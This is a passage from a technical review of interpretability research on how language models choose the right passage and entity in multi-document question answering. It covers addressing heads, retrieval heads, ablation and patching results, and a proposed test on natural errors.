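Basu and colleagues compared their circuit with random ones, but only to show that removing it harms accuracy. Jin and colleagues say that PH3's effect on a model's other abilities is unexplored, and the later comparison on Gemma shows that this effect can be large. None of the five results was tested with the passages in reverse order, so some of the gain in each may have come from favouring a passage's position.

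## Tests on real passages

Researchers found nearly all the circuits described so far using prompts built from templates. Real documents are less regular, so a head that selects between Dahl and Moe in two matching sentences may behave differently on a page of encyclopedia text.

### How templates differ from real questions

MuSiQue, a widely used test set, contains questions that require combining facts from two to four passages. An example is "Where did the author of *Princeps Pastorum* die?" One passage names the author, Pope John XXIII, and another gives his place of death.

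| | Typical template | Real multi-document question |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | One token | Often several tokens |
| Mentions | Each candidate appears once | A name can appear in many passages |
| Wording | The same sentence frame throughout | A different wording in each passage |
| Reference | The question names the entity | The question may only describe it |
| Sample | Often only prompts where the distractor had an effect | Every question |

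In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2023) deliberately required every answer to be one token and allowed only one item in the text to match the question. These rules make results easy to measure, but they exclude much of what could go wrong in real passages.

When a name appears more than once, the model has to find the mention that states the relevant fact, not just the name. Repetition can also disrupt a circuit directly, as it did in GPT-2 small when Wang and colleagues mentioned Mary a second time.

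Varied wording gives induction heads fewer exact phrases to match. Gur-Arieh and colleagues added filler sentences to their lists, but the statements between the fillers kept the same sentence frame, so the same phrases still repeated.

Zheng and Shi computed their recovery figures only on prompts where the distractor had a clear effect, so the figures do not show how often distractors cause errors. The graph study of retrieval-augmented errors used natural questions, but it grouped wrong-passage names with every other kind of wrong answer.

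### Heads that link a description to its entity

The strongest evidence from real questions comes from Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Route*. While building a search system, they studied how Qwen3-4B identifies the person meant by a phrase such as "the author of *Princeps Pastorum*". They found that eight of the model's 1,152 attention heads are responsible for much of this process, and called them addressing heads.

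To find them, they measured how much of a head's output at a word in the question comes from the mentions of a given entity in the passages. For head $h$, question token $t$ and entity $e$, whose mentions occupy the positions $M_e$, this share is

$$s_h(t,e)=\frac{\left\lVert\sum_{j\in M_e}A_{tj}\,W_O v_j\right\rVert}{\left\lVert\sum_{j}A_{tj}\,W_O v_j\right\rVert}.$$

The share reflects what the head writes as well as where it attends, unlike an attention weight. An entity's score for a head is the entity's highest share at any token of the question.

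The selection used 600 artificial questions and no labels from the test sets. A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, read each passage in the collection and wrote descriptions of the entities in it. Each artificial question used one of these descriptions, and the prompt contained the source passage and the nine passages most similar to it. Liu and colleagues kept the eight heads that ranked the described entity highest on average, all in layers 18 to 22 of the model's 36 layers. On 400 new artificial questions, the heads' combined scores ranked the right entity first 59.0% of the time.

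Next came an ablation on 304 MuSiQue questions that combine two facts. Each prompt contained the two passages with the evidence and four distractor passages. The researchers replaced each head's output with its average and measured the model's accuracy:

| Heads replaced | Artificial questions | MuSiQue, entity described | MuSiQue, entity named |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 76.5% | 40.1% | 62.5% |
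| Eight addressing heads | 48.5% | 19.7% | 53.6% |
| Same heads, only at the description | – | 27.0% | – |
| Same heads, at as many other tokens | – | 37.2% | – |
| Eight random heads, layers 18–22 | down 1.5–2.8 points | down 2.0–4.0 points | down 1.3–3.0 points |

When the question described the entity, removing the addressing heads cut the number of correct answers from about 122 to about 60. When the question named the entity, accuracy fell by 8.9 points, which was 11.5 points less than the drop for descriptions (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 19.1). The heads therefore matter more when the model has to work out which entity a description refers to.

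The effect also depended on where the heads' output was replaced. Replacing it only at the words of the description caused about 13 of the 20.4 points lost, while replacing it at the same number of other tokens caused a loss of about 3. The comparison with random heads is less thorough because it used only three sets, which cannot give a p-value below 0.25 by the counting rule from the previous section. However, even the most harmful random set caused a drop only a fifth as large as the addressing heads did.

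A further experiment is closer to the choice between Dahl and Moe. The researchers took 300 artificial questions whose source passage also mentioned another entity of the same type, and edited the passage to include a made-up name. The heads ranked the made-up name first in 25% of cases when the description applied to it, but in only 3% when it replaced the other entity. Their rankings therefore depended on what the text said about each name, not just on whether the name was of the right type.

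Still, 25% is far below the 59.0% for ordinary names. The two sets of questions differ, but the gap suggests that the heads work less well when the model has no stored information about a name. If so, the heads may be less reliable for the invented bridge designers than for popes.

### Reading the question's words instead of the last token

Longer questions can contain one description inside another, such as "the birthplace of the author of *Princeps Pastorum*". Liu and colleagues tested whether the heads identified each unnamed entity in such questions. They placed the passages with the evidence among ten passages and counted how often an entity had one of the five highest scores. They repeated the count using only the scores at the last token of the question.

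| Entity to identify | All question tokens | Last token only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Second unnamed entity, three-fact questions | 85.3% | 52.3% |
| Third unnamed entity, four-fact questions | 85.0% | 36.2% |
| Every unnamed entity, three-fact questions | 79.8% | 42.3% |
| Every unnamed entity, four-fact questions | 75.6% | 16.5% |

Reading the heads' scores at every token works better than reading them only at the last token, because the model identifies the entity each description refers to while processing that description. The passages come before the question, so the tokens of "the author of *Princeps Pastorum*" can already attend to the mention of John XXIII and collect information about him. The tokens of a later phrase in the same question do this for a different entity. By the last token, the heads no longer need to attend to every intermediate entity again, so their scores there contain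 little information about the intermediate steps.

Layer traces and many interchange interventions measure only the last token, so they can miss a wrong-passage error that occurs at an earlier token. If the model attached the wrong author to the description, the later lookup could work correctly and still return the wrong place of death. The box experiments and the reflexive signal provide similar evidence from templates, since in both a word in the question collects information that the last token later uses.

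The addressing heads also differ from the positional signal found in the list experiments. Removing the position encoding from these heads barely changed their rankings, so they match content rather than position. The rankings do depend on the model processing the question and passages together. On a scale that gives 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, the average score fell from 0.734 to 0.332 when the model processed the question and each passage separately. Chance would give 0.169.

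### What the ablation leaves open

The study shows what correct answers require but not what produces a wrong entity, because the researchers reported accuracy and not the model's wrong answers. Without its addressing heads, Qwen3-4B might have named a place from a distractor passage, answered with the author's name, or given something unrelated to the passages.

The intact model also got 59.9% of the MuSiQue questions that described an entity instead of naming it wrong. Naming the entity raised accuracy by 22.4 points, which suggests that trouble with the description contributed to roughly a third of these natural errors. However, a name also makes the relevant passage easier to find in other ways. It is unknown whether the addressing heads pointed to the wrong entity in those cases.

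Even a wrong ranking would not be enough to explain an error. The model answered 76.5% of the artificial questions correctly, although the heads gave the right entity the highest score in only 59.0%, so it must often have answered correctly when another entity scored highest.

### Evidence that circuits carry over

The idea that one mechanism serves many kinds of question dates to at least 2023. Variengien and Winsor built 15 retrieval tasks, ranging from questions about stories to translation and code, and tested 18 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They copied the last token's state at a middle layer from one prompt into another. When the state came from a prompt asking for the city in its story, a model asked for the main character in a story set in Paris would answer "Paris" instead.

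The middle layers had therefore encoded the request, and later layers applied it to whatever text was present. In 98 of the 106 combinations of model and task, the answer kept at least 70% of its normal probability. The swap worked even when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other.

They also used the swap to correct wrong answers. Adding a sentence to the story led Pythia-12b to name a different city and left its accuracy at 15.5%. Copying in the middle-layer state from a single clean prompt raised accuracy to 97.5%. This suggests that the added text had changed what the model was set to look up, while the later lookup still worked. However, the added sentences were meant to mislead the model, whereas the passage about Moe just describes another bridge.

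Newer work shows that individual heads identified on one task can also matter on another. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, put one fact into a long text and asked questions whose answers did not repeat its wording. They scored each head by how much it raised the right answer's logit when reading the fact, compared with reading an equally long stretch of other text. Removing the 50 top-scoring heads from Qwen3-8B lowered its accuracy on MuSiQue from 0.55 to 0.08, although no MuSiQue questions were used to choose them. Removing random heads changed accuracy by at most 0.05.

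The result was less consistent in the Gemma 3 and OLMo 3.1 models, where heads chosen by the older copying test mattered more for MuSiQue. Gema and colleagues also scored heads only on trials where the model's answer was largely right, so their selection may favour heads that support correct answers over heads that cause errors.

Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2024), in *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, compared heads across tasks more directly by training models separately on several long-text tasks and recording every head's retrieval score. In Llama-3-8B, the scores on MuSiQue and on questions with one relevant passage had a cosine similarity of 0.84, where 1 means the same pattern. Scores on most artificial versions of a task also resembled those on the real version, with similarities above 0.66. The exceptions were versions made only of symbols, such as lists of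 random keys and values.

A model trained on the symbolic version scored 0.48 on real questions with one relevant passage, compared with more than 0.80 for a model trained on real data. Copying the real-data model's activations into the heads that both models used raised the score to 0.73, while copying them into random heads raised it to only 0.50. So the weaker model had many of the right heads, but those heads worked poorly. On MuSiQue, copying activations into the shared heads did little better than copying them into random ones.

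Studies of simpler circuits provide further support. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that removing four induction heads from the model OLMoE reduced correct copying on ordinary web text 7.5 times as much as removing random heads from the same layers. Its method had found the four heads using artificial sequences. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports that a circuit for matching verbs to their subjects also worked on natural sentences, though it failed when an adverb came just before the verb.

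### Evidence that they change with the prompt

Small changes to a template can make a known circuit inadequate. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote several versions of the same task, found a circuit for each, and tested each circuit on the other versions. Both circuits worked on each other's version in only 43 of 136 pairs. In 86 pairs only one did, and in seven neither did.

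One of their tasks resembles the bridge question, since the prompt lists objects in boxes and asks what one box contains. A circuit from Qwen2.5-7B for questions about the first box reproduced 93% of the model's margin on those questions, but only 27% of its margin on questions about the eighth box. The positional signal probably explains the drop, because it is sharp at the start of a list but may need to be combined with other signals further on.

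*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that GPT-2 small used different circuits for different wordings of a grammar task. The paper concludes that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because a task can be worded in unlimited ways.

Variengien and Winsor had already found such variation within the common structure. In Pythia-2.8b, the individual heads that retrieved the answer changed from prompt to prompt. One head helped to name the city in a story only if the city was Cusco. A circuit identified using one set of names could therefore miss heads that matter for another.

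The set of active heads can even change within one answer. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* recorded which heads in Llama-3.1-8B were copying from the relevant text at each generated token. About 13 were active at a time, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads were active at least once. The sets at neighbouring tokens had an average overlap of only 0.28, measured the same way as for the entrainment heads. An experiment with one-token answers captures only one of these sets and would miss the heads that copy the rest of a longer name.

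Switching off the heads that were active at each step hurt accuracy far more than switching off the usual retrieval heads. As the researchers switched off more active heads, some of the usual ones took over the copying, but accuracy still fell from 1.0 to 0. They found a similar pattern on questions from HotpotQA, another test that combines facts from different passages. The comparison is somewhat unfair, though. They chose the active heads by first watching the model produce the same token, so the heads they found copying it were almost bound to matter.

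The choice of heads also depends heavily on the selection method. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* chose heads by how much attention the question's words paid to the relevant passage. Only eight of its top 32 heads in Llama-3.1-8B were also in the top 32 by the copying test. The paper argues that copying-based heads carry over poorly between domains and cites Zhao and colleagues, who found lower similarities when the task was to name the documents supporting a claim. For Llama-3-8B, the similarity between that task and MuSiQue was 0.59.

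The copying test may be a bigger cause of this than the artificial text. When the researchers applied the question-based measure to the artificial needle test, the heads they selected scored 46.8 at ranking passages, compared with 47.5 for heads chosen on natural questions and 43.4 for heads from the copying test. Artificial text can therefore help find useful heads if the measure captures what real questions require.

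Tests of the addressing heads show that purpose matters too. When Liu and colleagues used these heads to guide a search for evidence, the share of relevant passages among the top five results rose by 8.4 percentage points. Heads chosen by the question-based method accounted for 2.4 points of that gain, and heads chosen by Gema and colleagues' method accounted for 1.2.

Circuits with different heads can implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using common tokens in some prompts and rare ones in others. The circuits looked different but worked on each other's prompts. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. Repeating the search on the same kind of prompt also gave different circuits.

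This objection is weaker against Rai and colleagues, because they tested whether each circuit still worked rather than relying on overlap alone. Together, the results suggest that the model takes similar broad steps on templates and real passages, forming a request, finding matching text and copying from it. They give much less reason to expect that a particular list of heads found using a template will explain a particular error in real passages.

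### A test on natural errors

A decisive test would start from wrong answers a model gives without intervention. No published study seems to have done this for wrong-passage errors. Researchers would run the model on real questions with several retrieved passages and keep every answer that names an entity of the right type from a passage that does not support that answer. They would also ask each question without the passages, to exclude wrong answers the model gives from memory.

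Automatic scoring is not reliable enough to identify a model's wrong answers. Gao and colleagues found that string matching had marked a correct answer as wrong in 36 of 200 HotpotQA samples. Wrong answers must also be collected separately for each model. *EXCISE* (2026) studied medical questions on which a distracting sentence had led a model to a particular wrong answer. Of the questions on which this happened to at least one of two models, it happened to both on only about 35%.

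For each error, researchers then need a nearly identical prompt that the model answers correctly. The easiest way to get one is to remove the distractor passages, and *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) compares prompts with 18 documents to prompts with only the relevant ones. But removing passages shortens the prompt and shifts every later token, which makes it hard to match internal states between the two prompts. Guo, Fang and colleagues instead renamed the subject of the distractor passage, which avoids this problem if the new name has the same number of tokens as the old one.

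Before patching, it would help to check whether the proposed heads are active in the failures. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) made this check for sums written in words. When a model did not use its circuit for ordinary numerals, it almost always got the sum wrong, but using the circuit did not guarantee a right answer. For real passages, low activity in the addressing heads might similarly predict some of the errors but not all of them.

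The main step is to copy the proposed heads' outputs from the correct run into the wrong run, both at the question's words and at the last token. The researchers should choose the heads in advance, using templates or other questions. They should also patch the heads all at once, because *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) found no single layer whose state restored the correct answer. Random heads from the same layers would again be the control.

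The share of errors explained is then

$$E=\frac{n_{\text{proposed}}-n_{\text{random}}}{N},$$

where $n_{\text{proposed}}$ is the number of errors that the proposed heads correct, $n_{\text{random}}$ is the average number that random sets correct, and $N$ is the number of errors collected. An error should count as corrected only if the model writes the whole right answer, since a higher margin at the first token may not be enough.

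Suppose the researchers collect 300 errors and find matching prompts for 240. Patching the proposed heads corrects 96 errors, and patching random sets of heads corrects 24 on average. The proposed heads therefore explain 96 − 24 = 72 of the 300 errors, or 24%. Dividing by 240 would give 30%, but would leave out the 60 errors that persisted no matter how the researchers edited the prompt.

The reverse patch, which copies the same heads' outputs from the wrong run into the correct one, is just as important. If it makes the model name the distractor, those outputs are enough to produce the error. An ablation like the one on the addressing heads cannot show this.

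Researchers could also usefully search for new heads on half of the errors and test them on the other half. If these heads explained far more errors than the heads found with templates, the templates would have pointed to the wrong components. If neither set explained many more errors than random heads, the cause might vary from question to question. The head that responds only to Cusco suggests that this is possible.
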